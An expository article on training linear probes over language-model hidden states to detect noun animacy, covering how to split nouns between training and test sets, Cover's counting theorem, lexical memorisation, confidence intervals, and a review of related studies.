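# Linear probes for concepts such as animacy, and what success on unseen words shows

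## Hidden states, probes and the concept of animacy

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal vectors to predict some property of the input. To probe for animacy, for example, a researcher might run the model on one sentence containing "nurse" and another containing "hammer", copy the vector that the model computes for each noun, and fit a classifier that correctly labels the first vector animate and the second inanimate.

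Separating two nouns shows almost nothing about the model, because a linear classifier can separate any two vectors that differ at all, and would have done just as well with the labels swapped. The result is more interesting when the classifier sorts hundreds of nouns, and even more so when it sorts nouns it wasn't trained on. Researchers then often write that the model "encodes" animacy, but that word covers at least five different claims, which call for different experiments. Telling these claims apart requires knowing where the vectors come from, what a probe does with them, and what linguists and psychologists mean by animacy, which is less settled than clear cases such as "nurse" and "hammer" suggest.

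### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. Common words are usually single tokens, and rarer words are split into several. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next, using an enormous quantity of text with no labels for animacy.

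Nearly all current language models are transformers, which look up a fixed vector for each token and then pass these vectors through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes each layer as making two additions to a running vector at each position in the text. An attention module adds information drawn from other positions. A small network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then processes the vector at each position separately and adds its result. The token's hidden state at layer l is the running vector after l layers, which is the starting vector plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many studies of animacy still use, has twelve layers, and each hidden state is a list of 768 numbers.

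The model computes its next-token probabilities from the hidden state at the last layer, which gives some reason to expect that state to contain some information about animacy. Words like "thought" and "smiled" are plausible after "the nurse" but mostly not after "the hammer", so the model can make better predictions if its hidden states reflect this difference.

The hidden state of "nurse" differs from sentence to sentence because attention mixes in information from other words. In GPT-2 and its successors, only earlier text affects the hidden state, while in BERT, an older model that researchers have probed a great deal, text on both sides does. A noun that is split into several tokens has several hidden states in each layer. Li (2025), in *Embedding derived animacy rankings offer insights into the sources of grammatical animacy*, found that GPT-2 splits "snake" and "sheep" this way while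 BERT keeps them whole, and averaged the hidden states of the tokens in each split word.

Linguists use "token" differently, to mean one occurrence of a word, while a word type is the word as a dictionary entry. "The nurse thanked the other nurse" therefore contains two word tokens of the type "nurse". Here, "token" means the model's input unit and "word token" means an occurrence of a word. The distinction between word types and word tokens matters when designing experiments. Li took up to thirty sentences for each word from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts, and averaged the word's vectors across them. This gives a vector for the word type but loses most of what any one sentence contributed.

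### The probing framework

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed the method and gave it a common notation. The original model f maps an input x to an output ŷ. For a language model, x is a text and ŷ is a prediction of the next token. The representation of x at layer l is f_l(x), in this case the hidden state of the noun. The probe g maps f_l(x) to ẑ, a guess at some property z, here either animate or inanimate. The researcher trains and tests g on a probing dataset D_P of inputs with their correct labels, and keeps f frozen throughout.

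A linear probe, typically a logistic regression, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state,

w · f_l(x) + b,

and assigns the label "animate" when the result is above zero. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The weight vector w is the probe direction: the further a hidden state lies along it, the more confident the classification.

The result is a score, usually accuracy, which Belinkov writes as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where D_O is the data used to train f. The notation is a reminder that an accuracy of 95 per cent never depends on the model alone, since another type of classifier or another list of nouns might well have given a different number. The notation also omits the output y, which is all that f was trained to get right but which plays no part in training g.

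Belinkov's review raises five concerns: what to compare a probe's score with, which type of classifier to use, whether a correlation between hidden states and a property supports any causal conclusion, how well a finite dataset represents its task, and the need to choose the property in advance. The review dates from 2021–22, before today's models, and its examples come mostly from BERT and the recurrent networks that preceded transformers. The concerns remain more relevant than the examples because they are about the method. Barez and colleagues still list "the model uses P" among the conclusions that probing cannot support by itself, and they recommend probes mainly for generating hypotheses to test with causal experiments.

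### What counts as animate

The last of those concerns, that someone has to define the property beforehand, is a bigger problem for animacy than one might expect, because definitions differ. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, define animacy as being alive and sentient. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, define it as being alive, sentient, or capable of intentional action. An oak is animate only under the second definition. Psychologists also disagree. According to *Is “earth” an animate thing?*, a study of Portuguese and British word ratings, some researchers have equated animacy with being human and others with self-propelled, goal-directed motion. Researchers have also differed on whether animacy has two classes, three classes, or degrees.

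Most probing work uses two classes, animate and inanimate. Linguists more often use a hierarchy, which in its simplest form ranks humans above animals and animals above objects, because languages differ in where along it their grammars separate animate from inanimate. Gregorio, Gay and colleagues (2025), in *The Cross-linguistic Role of Animacy in Grammar Structures*, accordingly define animacy as the degree to which people perceive a thing as alive and sentient.

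Human ratings support the idea of degrees, though not quite that order. The psychologists VanArsdall and Blunt had about 1,500 English speakers rate 1,200 nouns on several scales, one of them running from non-living to living. Westbury (2023), in *Why are human animacy judgments continuous rather than categorical?*, grouped the living/non-living ratings by category, with these averages on a scale of 100:

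| Category | Average rating | Number of words |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 96.2 | 96 |
| Other creatures | 94.0 | 33 |
| Humans | 92.6 | 283 |
| Plants | 59.7 | 87 |
| Imaginary beings | 49.1 | 18 |
| Natural things | 19.7 | 29 |
| Artefacts | 17.1 | 273 |

Animals score slightly higher than humans, the reverse of their order in the grammatical hierarchy. Ratings for "living" and "animate" correlate fairly closely, although the concepts differ and a unicorn might score low on "living" but high on "animate".

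A binary label can still be useful. *Exploring word memorability* reports that the ratings of the same 1,200 words are strongly bimodal, with most nouns near one end of the scale or the other. Nouns in the middle are harder to label. When Gregorio and colleagues had native speakers check the output of an automatic animacy classifier, the speakers confirmed the English labels for 97 per cent of human nouns and all the inanimate ones, but for only 78 per cent of non-human animates, a class that includes plants and microorganisms. The researchers could not tell whether the speakers or the classifier had made the mistakes.

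Researchers handle borderline cases by choosing their nouns, and their choices differ. Gregorio and colleagues count living things, spirits and imaginary beings as animate. Punzo and colleagues contrast nouns for persons with nouns for artefacts, substances, events and the like, and leave out animals. Li contrasts animals with objects. Each choice is reasonable, but probes trained on the three sets of labels would be trained to detect somewhat different properties, all called animacy.

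Li's results show how the choice can affect the findings. At each layer, Li subtracted the average vector of the object nouns from that of the animal nouns, then scored every noun by how far it lay along the resulting direction. In BERT, animals ranked above humans and humans above objects at every layer. GPT-2 gave the same order at eleven of its twelve layers, though the gap between animals and humans was not statistically significant in most of them. Li reads this as agreement with human ratings, but the support is weaker than it looks because Li used animal nouns and not human nouns to compute the direction. Anything that distinguishes text about animals from text about objects, such as mentions of fur or habitats, would push animals up the scale whether or not it has to do with being animate.

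### Why English makes a good test

Some languages mark animacy in their grammar. In Russian, as Gregorio and colleagues point out, animate and inanimate direct objects differ in form. English barely marks animacy on its nouns ("farmer" and "hammer" have the same ending), so it shows mainly in the words a noun appears with. For example, Hanna and colleagues note that only animate things walk or think. Linguists call such limits on what a verb or adjective can go with selectional constraints. Punzo and colleagues give a pair of unfinished sentences whose endings depend on such a constraint. "The bridge was inspected by the" needs a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" needs a word like "storm".

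Li also collects weaker effects of animacy from earlier linguistic work. English speakers are more likely to put an animate recipient straight after the verb ("gave the nurse a hammer"), to use 's for an animate owner, and to choose the passive when whatever undergoes the action is more animate than whatever causes it. These are tendencies, so one such choice in a single sentence doesn't establish that a noun is animate.

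A probe for animacy in English cannot rely much on spelling. A model trained only on text also has no visual evidence of what moves, so if its hidden states separate "nurse" from "hammer", the separation must come from how people use the words. Hanna and colleagues recall an early example from 1990, when Elman trained a very small network to predict the next word of an artificial language and found that its vectors for animate and inanimate nouns formed distinct clusters.

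The same fact causes the main difficulty. If a model assigns a low probability to a shoe doing something that only living things do, it may be responding to the shoe being inanimate. Or, as Hanna and colleagues suggest, it may only associate the word "shoe" with verbs that take inanimate objects, without representing anything more general. For ordinary nouns in ordinary sentences, both possibilities lead to the same behaviour.

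### What "the model encodes animacy" can mean

Early papers on probing were vague about what a good score meant. Belinkov found that they referred to the quality, readability or extractability of information, often without defining these terms. Some interpreted a successful linear probe as revealing features that the model uses. For animacy, it helps to separate the following claims.

1. Some classifier can predict the label from the hidden states. The label is then decodable, but this is a low bar, because hidden states carry a good deal of information about which word is present. A classifier flexible enough to act as a lookup table could recover animacy from them, and could equally recover a label that someone had assigned to each word by tossing a coin. To give the score any meaning, researchers have to compare it with what the same classifier achieves on poorer inputs or on arbitrary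 labels.

2. A single linear rule predicts the label, and it goes on working for nouns outside the probe's training set. A memorised list of nouns would be no help here, so the evidence has to come from held-out nouns: nouns that the researcher keeps back when training the probe, although the language model itself has normally met them many times.

3. The rule tracks animacy and not one of its companions. Serra, Pandeirada and VanArsdall (2024), in *Animacy in cognition*, mention several: animate things can think, reproduce and move purposefully, and people see them as similar to humans. A rule for any of these would sort most nouns correctly, new ones included. What is needed is cases in which the properties come apart. They exist, since participants in *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour* sometimes gave the same picture quite different ratings on different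 dimensions of animacy.

4. The hidden state tracks the individual in the sentence and not only the word. Gregorio and colleagues use the example of "bat", which can be an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Hanna and colleagues go further and take a peanut that falls in love: the word has its usual sense, peanuts as a type are inanimate, and this one is animate. Only experiments that hold the noun constant and vary the context can test for this.

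5. The model uses the feature, in the sense that its output would change if the hidden state lost or reversed it. A probe leaves the model's computation untouched, so this takes an intervention.

A claim in the list doesn't always include the ones above it. A model might use the animacy of word types when it predicts verbs and still fail to adjust for the peanut. It might use animacy in a form that no linear rule can detect, which is one reason Barez and colleagues warn against inferring from a low probe score that a property is absent. A hidden state might also hold a clean, general, context-sensitive trace of animacy that no later layer uses, which Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence, and the experiment with held-out nouns bears most directly on the second, that one linear rule carries over to new words.

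## How a probe is trained on some nouns and tested on others

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher trains a linear probe to distinguish animate from inanimate nouns using a language model's hidden states, each containing 4,096 numbers, as in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The researcher collects 240 English nouns, half of them animate, and randomly divides them into 160 for training the probe, 40 for choosing its settings (the validation set), and 40 for testing it, keeping each set half animate. The finished probe labels 37 of the 40 test nouns correctly, an accuracy of 92.5 per cent.

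### Choosing the nouns

Every noun needs a label before the experiment starts. Two people can label the list independently and drop the nouns they disagree about, or the researcher can take nouns from near the two ends of a published scale, such as VanArsdall and Blunt's ratings. Leaving out borderline nouns such as "fungus" and "robot" makes the labels more reliable but also makes the test easier. The score then applies only to clear cases, although the probe will also label words like "fungus" and "justice".

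Words with two senses cause a different problem. "Mouse" can mean an animal or a computer device, so neither label is right for the word type. Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015), in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, encountered this problem with static word vectors, which give each word type one fixed vector learned from the words it occurs with. They grouped pairs of words by the difference between their vectors, and the group for present and past tenses ("know" and "knew") also included "utensil" and "saw", because the tool and the past tense of "see" share a vector and the verb is far more common. A hidden state can reflect which sense a word has in a sentence, but a sentence that makes the sense of "mouse" clear also tends to reveal the label. Dropping the word is simpler. The researcher should do so at the start, because dropping "mouse" after seeing the probe get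 it wrong would inflate the score.

It also helps if the animate and inanimate nouns are about equally common and equally long, since hidden states may reflect word frequency and length, and a probe could use either instead of animacy to tell the two groups apart.

### From a noun to a hidden state

Next, the researcher puts each noun into the same neutral frame, for example "Yesterday they talked about the ...", and runs the model. Nothing needs to follow the noun, because Llama, like GPT-2, processes text from left to right.

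In ordinary sentences, nurses are sometimes tired and hammers are sometimes rusty, so a probe trained on such sentences might partly learn to detect tiredness and rust. With a shared frame, any difference between two hidden states must come from the nouns, but the experiment can't show whether the model adjusts to context. A single frame may also have quirks, so a careful researcher might use 25 frames, which gives 25 hidden states for each noun and 6,000 altogether.

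If the tokenizer splits a noun into pieces, the researcher has to choose which piece's hidden state to give the probe, or average them. Suppose it splits "armadillo" into "arm" and "adillo". A left-to-right model computes the hidden state of "arm" before it reaches "adillo", so that state would be the same if the word were just "arm". Researchers usually use the last piece, because only there has the model processed the whole word. Averaging makes more sense for BERT, which reads in both directions. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) did this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* when they probed BERT for parts of speech.

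The right token to probe also depends on the property. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Grammaticality is a property of the whole sentence, so they used the hidden state of the last token, generally a punctuation mark.

Researchers can't reliably predict which layer a property will be easiest to read from, so they usually train a separate probe on each layer and compare them. Wang and colleagues did this for six models and found that the middle layers generally worked best.

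### Fitting the logistic regression

The probe now has 160 training vectors, each with a label y, which is 1 for animate and 0 for inanimate. For a hidden state h, it computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A weighted sum of 0 gives p = 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. The probe classifies a noun as "animate" when the sum is above zero, which is the same as p being above 0.5.

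Training looks for the w and b that minimise a loss, averaged over the N training examples:

loss = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖².

Wang and colleagues used the same loss for grammaticality. The first part of the loss measures how badly the probabilities fit the labels. If "nurse" gets p = 0.9, it adds about 0.1 to the sum, whereas p = 0.01 would add 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. The second part, the L2 penalty, is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a number α that the researcher sets.

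With hidden states of only two numbers, one could draw all this on paper. Each noun would be a dot, and the dots where w · h + b = 0 would form a straight line, with animate nouns on one side and inanimate nouns on the other. The probe direction w is an arrow at right angles to that line, and changing b slides the line along the arrow without turning it. The distance of a noun from the line is

(w · h + b) / ‖w‖,

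with a plus sign on the animate side and a minus sign on the other. In 4,096 dimensions the boundary is a flat surface of 4,095 dimensions, called a hyperplane, but the formulas don't change.

The penalty limits the size of the weights. Multiplying w and b by ten leaves the boundary and all the predicted labels unchanged, but it pushes every probability closer to 0 or 1. If some hyperplane separates all the training nouns, an algorithm without a penalty can therefore keep reducing the loss forever by making the weights larger.

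The penalty also affects which boundary the probe learns. A very small α puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest nouns on either side. With a very large α, the probe direction approaches the difference between the average animate vector and the average inanimate one, as in Li's method.

### Why a perfect score on the training nouns is worthless

If the researcher shuffles the 160 training labels, so that "nurse" and "brick" share one label and "doctor" and "hammer" share the other, a linear classifier can still fit all of them. This follows from a theorem about how many ways a hyperplane can divide a set of points.

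There are 2^N ways to sort N points into two classes. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how many of them a hyperplane can produce. The result usually carries Cover's name and the date of a 1965 journal article, although the 1964 report credits several earlier proofs, including one by the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. For points in d dimensions, and a hyperplane that doesn't have to pass through the origin, the number is

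C(N, d) = 2 × [the sum of the binomial coefficients (N − 1 choose k), for k from 0 to d].

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Take N points and add one more. Each division that a hyperplane could already make is still possible, with the new point on one side or the other. For some of these divisions, a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point, and a tiny nudge will then put the point on whichever side one likes, so these divisions count twice. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are C(N, d − 1) of them. Hence

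C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1),

and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

If N is no larger than d + 1, the sum includes all the binomial coefficients and equals 2^N, so a hyperplane can produce every possible labelling. In a plane, a line can separate three points however they are labelled, if they don't all lie on one line. For four points at the corners of a square, a line can produce 14 of the 16 labellings. In the other two, each pair of opposite corners shares a label and the two pairs have different labels. In 4,096 dimensions the limit is 4,097 points, so a hyperplane exists for each of the roughly 10^48 ways to label 160 nouns.

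The theorem assumes that the points are in general position. For 160 points in 4,096 dimensions, this means that no hidden state is exactly a weighted average of the others, even allowing negative weights. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, a textbook on neural networks, warn that the number of separable labellings may be much lower when the assumption fails. The assumption probably holds for the hidden states of 160 different nouns. But a strong penalty could easily stop a probe from reaching the perfect fit that the theorem guarantees, so a training score below 100 per cent on shuffled labels wouldn't contradict the theorem.

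Using 25 frames doesn't make the training score much more informative. The 160 training nouns then give 4,000 hidden states, which is still below the limit. If these are in general position, a hyperplane could separate them even if the researcher labeled each sentence by coin toss, so that "nurse" was labeled animate in some frames and inanimate in others.

According to Reed and Marks, a hyperplane can produce half of all labellings of 2(d + 1) points in d dimensions. When d is large, the share drops steeply around that number of points, from nearly all to nearly none. The number is 8,194 for the invented experiment, and few people have a list of that many nouns whose animacy is clear. For GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, it is 1,538. Wang and colleagues used far more points than the halfway number, with 50,000 sentences from books and newspapers and a scrambled copy of nearly every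 one.

### What makes the score on new nouns informative

Cover also asked what a set of labelled points implies about a new one. The report calls a new point ambiguous if one hyperplane that fits the training labels puts it in the first class, and another that fits them equally well puts it in the second. The chance of this, for a random labelling that a hyperplane can produce, is

C(N, d − 1) / C(N, d),

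which equals 1 whenever N is no larger than d. In the abstract of the 1965 article, Cover concludes that ambiguity remains likely unless the training points outnumber the capacity of the separating surfaces, which for hyperplanes is about two points per adjustable weight.

With 160 training nouns, every test noun is therefore ambiguous, meaning that the training labels alone don't determine how a probe will classify it. One hyperplane fits all the training labels and puts the test noun with the animate ones, and another fits them just as well and puts it with the inanimate ones.

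Yet probes often classify new nouns correctly, for two reasons that Cover deliberately left out of the analysis. Points of the same category may cluster together, and training methods tend to put the boundary midway between the two groups. If the hidden states of animate nouns were scattered without any pattern, a well-placed boundary would not help, and the probe would score about 50 per cent on the test nouns. A score well above that therefore depends on how the language model has arranged the nouns, whether by animacy or by a property correlated with it.

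### Lookup tables and lexical memorisation

Testing a probe on unseen nouns requires keeping every hidden state for those nouns out of training. In the version with 25 frames, the researcher could shuffle all 6,000 hidden states and set aside 1,000 for testing. The probe would not have received those exact vectors in training, but "nurse" would almost certainly be in both sets.

Pimentel and colleagues describe a "probe" that exploits this without any learned parameters. If a word type occurred in training, it returns the label from there, and otherwise it returns the most common label. Its accuracy is

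1 − (u × e),

where u is the share of test word tokens whose type is new, and e is the share of test labels that differ from the most common one. In the shuffled test u is practically zero, so this lookup table scores 100 per cent without using the hidden states for anything except working out which word is present. When all the test nouns are new, u is 1 and e is one half, and the score falls to 50 per cent.

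Pimentel and colleagues had control tasks in mind, in which each word type gets a random label, but the calculation applies to any task with one label per word type. Although a linear probe isn't a lookup table, the 25 hidden states of "nurse" are likely to resemble each other, so a boundary that puts 20 of them on the animate side will usually put the other 5 there too, even if it has nothing to do with animacy.

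Researchers ran into this problem before they began probing transformers, when they were training classifiers on static word vectors to recognise pairs like "dog" and "animal", in which the second word names a category that includes the first. If the training data correctly pair "animal" with "dog", "cat" and "cow", a classifier can learn that "animal" is the sort of word that names a category. It will then accept "animal" with any other word. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, attribute this diagnosis to a 2015 paper by Levy and colleagues, and Vylomova and colleagues also credit 2014 work by Weeds and colleagues. Levy and colleagues called the problem lexical memorization and proposed a lexical split, in which the training and test sets have no words in common.

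A lexical split, in which the training and test sets share no words, can discard much of the data when the examples are word pairs. Shwartz and colleagues kept only 28,295 of their 70,679 pairs, because a pair with one word on each side of the split cannot go in either set. An animacy probe labels one noun at a time, so a lexical split discards no examples, and there is little reason to leave it out.

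Shwartz and colleagues also defend the ordinary random split for practical use. Someone tagging animals and people in a newspaper will mostly encounter words from the training data, and what a classifier has memorized about them is helpful. The lexical split tests whether a rule carries over to other words.

A test on unseen words can still be easy. Vylomova and colleagues added more and more random word pairs to a test set that shared no words with the training set. Precision (the share of accepted pairs that were right) fell rapidly for their standard classifiers, which had been trained only on genuine examples. It fell much less when training also included deliberately wrong pairs. An animacy probe could likewise do well on "surgeon" and "spanner" but poorly on a more mixed list of unseen nouns.

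### Leaks between the splits

A lexical split can still put forms of the same word in both the training and test sets. If "nurse" is a training noun and "nurses" a test noun, they count as different strings, but the probe has in effect already been trained on the test noun. Compounds cause the same problem when they share a head, the part that determines what kind of thing the whole word names, as "teacher" and "schoolteacher" or "truck" and "fire truck" do. The problem is worse when the probe uses the hidden state at the last piece of a split word. If the tokenizer divides "schoolteacher" into "school" and "teacher", the probe is tested on a hidden state for the same token it was trained on.

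The solution is to group the nouns into families before dividing them, and to put each family entirely in one set. Unrelated nouns can also share an ending, as "dentist" and "pianist" might if both finish with the token "ist". Restricting the list to single-token nouns avoids this but leaves out many rarer words. Similarity in meaning is harder to remove. Training on "doctor" helps the probe classify "surgeon" in the test set, and only a category split, which keeps whole categories out of training, addresses this.

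Information about the test nouns can also leak in when the researcher uses their scores to choose a probe. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and with five values of α for each there are 160 probes to choose from. The best test score among them tends to overstate that probe's accuracy, because it is partly due to luck. If ten probes would each get 85 per cent of nouns right in the long run, and their errors are independent, the best of the ten will get about 37 of 40 test nouns right on average, or 93 per cent. Probes on neighbouring layers make many of the same errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

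To prevent this, the researcher uses the 40 validation nouns to choose the layer and penalty, then scores the test nouns once with those settings. Wang and colleagues similarly set aside a fifth of their artificial data to choose the layer and penalty, then tested their probes on collections of sentences that linguists and other annotators had judged.

The validation nouns must also be new to the probe. Levy and colleagues split the vocabulary between training and test but took their validation data from the training part. Shwartz and colleagues noticed that tuning on such data favours settings that let the classifier memorise individual words, and that these settings do worse when the words change. They therefore gave the validation set its own vocabulary. For an animacy probe, validation on new sentences about nouns from the training set would tend to favour too small a penalty, or a layer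 at which word identity is especially easy to read.

### How much 37 out of 40 can establish

Someone tossing a coin for each of the 40 test nouns would get 37 or more right about once in a hundred million attempts, so chance is not a serious explanation of the result. The probe's accuracy on other nouns of the same kind is much less certain.

The textbook formula for a 95 per cent interval, with accuracy a on n cases, is

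a ± 1.96 √(a(1 − a)/n).

Here it gives 84.3 to 100.7 per cent, and the upper end is impossible. The Wilson interval behaves better with small samples and scores near 100 per cent. With z = 1.96, its centre and half-width are

centre = (a + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n),

half-width = [z / (1 + z²/n)] × √(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²).

For 37 out of 40, the interval is centred on 88.8 per cent with a half-width of 8.6 points, so it runs from about 80 to 97 per cent.

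This is wide enough to affect comparisons. If a cruder method gets 34 of the same nouns right, the probe leads by 7.5 points, or three nouns. Even if the probe also got all 34 of those right, the two methods would differ on only three nouns, and if they are equally good, there is a one in four chance that all three differences favour the same method. Narrowing the interval to about three points either side of 92.5 per cent would take roughly 300 test nouns.

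Using more sentences for each test noun does not give a proportionally larger sample, because sentences about the same noun are not independent. If the probe gets "nurse" right in one neutral frame, it will probably get it right in the others. With 25 frames for each test noun there are 1,000 test cases, and 925 correct answers would again be 92.5 per cent. With n = 1,000, the textbook formula gives an interval of plus or minus 1.6 points, which is too narrow because the formula assumes independent cases.

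How much this matters depends on ρ, the correlation between the probe's being right in one sentence and its being right in another sentence with the same noun. With 25 sentences per noun, the 1,000 cases are worth about

1,000 / (1 + 24ρ)

independent ones. If the probe is always either right or wrong about a noun in every frame, ρ is 1 and the 1,000 sentences are worth exactly 40. At ρ = 0.9 they are worth 44, and at ρ = 0.5 they are worth 77. Extra frames do make the score for each noun steadier, but they tell the researcher nothing about nouns that aren't on the list.

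The simplest solution is to average the probe's probabilities over each noun's 25 frames and calculate the interval from the 40 results, one per noun. Another is to draw 40 nouns from the test set at random, allowing repeats, keep all the sentences for each noun drawn, and recompute the accuracy. Repeating this several thousand times shows how much the accuracy varies. Drawing individual sentences instead would again make the accuracy look more precise than it is.

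Even the wider interval treats the trained probe as fixed, although a different set of 160 training nouns would have produced a somewhat different boundary. Repeating the procedure with new random divisions of the 240 nouns shows how much the score varies with the division, but the repetitions share nouns, so they aren't independent experiments. The interval also assumes that the test nouns are a random sample of the nouns the researcher wants to describe. If twelve of the twenty animate test nouns are medical occupations, the effective sample is smaller than 40, and the score is little evidence of how the probe would classify a noun like "jellyfish".

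## What experiments with held-out words have found

No published study seems to have trained a logistic regression on a current model's hidden states for some animate and inanimate nouns and scored it on others. The closest studies either probe for other properties of words or find a direction for animacy by subtracting one average from another.

### Word clusters and property norms

In 1990, Elman trained a recurrent network on short sentences built from 29 nouns and verbs. The network processed one word at a time and passed its hidden state to the next step. Elman averaged each word's hidden states over all its occurrences, then grouped the averages by similarity. The groups separated nouns from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and humans from animals.

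Neither the network nor the clustering method used labels, so there were none to memorise, but also none to score the clusters against. A clustering algorithm always produces groups, and a person then has to decide which to call animate. The task was also much easier than it would have been with ordinary English, because Elman generated the sentences from templates that specified which kinds of noun could go with which verbs. This built animacy into the text as a strict rule.

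Researchers can label real words using property norms, which record the features that people mention when asked to describe things, such as "is green" or "is a fruit". Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are Distributional Representations Ready for the Real World?*, tested how well static word vectors predict such features, and Punzo and colleagues cite them for the finding that animacy is hard to recover from these vectors. The difficulty may come partly from the labels, because someone describing a dog may not mention that it is alive, and the dog is then labeled as lacking that feature.

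Derby, Miller and Devereux (2021), in *Representation and Pre-Activation of Lexical-Semantic Knowledge in Neural Language Models*, applied much the same method to hidden states. They used a 24-layer version of GPT-2 and an older two-layer recurrent model, and took their labels from property norms for 638 concepts. For each word, they collected up to 500 sentences and averaged its hidden states at each layer. They then trained a separate logistic regression for each feature that at least five words had. For each probe, they divided the words into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated the groups until every word had been tested, so all their scores are for held-out words.

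The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of accepted words that really have the feature) with recall (the share of words with the feature that the probe accepts):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Accuracy would be misleading for rare features. If 10 of the 638 words name fruits, a probe that always answers "no" is right 98 per cent of the time, but it finds no fruits and its F1 is zero. One that always answers "yes" gets about 3 on a scale of 100. These were GPT-2's average scores at the best layer for each type of feature:

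| Type of feature | Example | State at the word | State just before the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic | is a fruit | 62.8 | 52.0 |
| Other perceptual | is loud | 44.0 | 38.1 |
| Functional | is eaten | 42.7 | 35.3 |
| Visual | is green | 42.5 | 36.3 |
| Encyclopaedic | has vitamins | 37.7 | 30.9 |

There is no separate figure for animacy. The most similar features are the taxonomic ones, which describe what kind of thing a word names, and these were the easiest to predict. The recurrent model did equally well on them and somewhat worse on the rest. The numbers are probably a little too high, because Derby and colleagues chose each probe's penalty using the same words they tested it on and included only the best layers in the table.

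The last column is the most surprising because it comes from hidden states one token before the word, when the model hasn't yet processed it. A single such state carries little information about the next word, but an average over hundreds of them summarises the contexts in which the word tends to occur, which is apparently enough to predict many of its features. A probe trained on averaged hidden states may therefore respond largely to the surrounding text. The shared neutral frame described earlier avoids this problem.

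### A direction from animals, applied to humans

Of the studies of animacy, Li's comes closest to a test on held-out nouns. It covered 170 words: 46 nouns for humans, 31 pronouns, and the rest nouns for animals and objects. Li computed the direction from only the animal and object nouns, so the human nouns were held out. Holding out a whole category makes this a harder test than sorting new animals from new objects.

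The direction carried over to some extent, since the human nouns ranked above the objects at every layer except GPT-2's last, where the objects scored slightly higher. Pronouns generally scored lower than human nouns, even though most of them usually refer to people.

The object nouns were not held out, however, and this weakens the comparison. Each object contributes to the average of the objects, so the direction is tilted slightly to suit every one of them, and the same goes for the animals. Suppose the vectors were pure noise, with d independent random numbers for each word and n words in each of the two groups. The animals would still score higher than the human nouns, by about

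√(d / 2n)

standard deviations, and the objects would score lower by the same amount. With GPT-2's 768 dimensions and about 45 words per group, the gap is nearly three standard deviations. Animals first, humans second and objects last is therefore the order to expect even if the vectors contained no trace of animacy.

Real hidden states are far from pure noise and vary mostly along a much smaller number of directions, so the effect on Li's results is probably smaller. From layer 3 to layer 9 of GPT-2, Li's human nouns differed significantly from the objects but not from the animals. This suggests that they lay closer to the animals, whereas noise would put them halfway between the two groups. A cleaner test would compute the direction from half of the animals and objects, then compare the human nouns with the other half.

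### Held-out words in more recent models

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used one list of words to define each direction and another to test it. They used two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. For the "good–bad" direction, for example, they took ten pairs of opposites such as "great" and "terrible", subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and averaged the ten differences. They made 32 such directions, scored 360 words on each, and compared the scores with ratings of the same words from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States.

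The correlations with the human ratings were all positive, from a little over 0.3 for the weakest scales to more than 0.8 for the strongest. This means they explained from about a tenth to about two thirds of the variation in the ratings. A direction computed from only twenty words can thus rank hundreds of others roughly as people would. The smaller model did slightly better than the larger one.

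None of the 32 scales was animacy. The survey included a related scale, "human–machine", but Kozlowski and Boutyline left it out because it was too similar to "natural–artificial". Their vectors also differ from the ones a noun probe would use. They gave the model prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the word, and averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in each prompt.

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied categories closer to animacy, such as "animal". They took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and estimated a vector for each category from 70 per cent of its words. The remaining words scored much higher on their category's vector than random words did. The study used the model's output vectors rather than its hidden states. Each token has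 a fixed output vector, which the model compares with its last hidden state when computing the probability that the token comes next. The result therefore describes how the model's vocabulary is arranged, regardless of the sentence a word appears in.

In the widest comparison of models, *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear probes on 25 models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. One probe was trained to identify a word's lexeme, or base form ("walk" for "walked"), and the other its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, accuracy for inflection stayed between about 90 and 100 per cent in all layers. Accuracy for the lexeme started at 80 to 100 per cent and fell in deeper layers.

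Li and Subramani also trained the same probes on random labels, with one label for each word form. This reduced accuracy by 40 to 60 percentage points for inflection but made almost no difference for the lexeme, where the probes learned arbitrary labels about as well as real ones. They could do this only because the same words occurred in both training and test data. Lexical memorisation therefore happens with linear probes on current models too.

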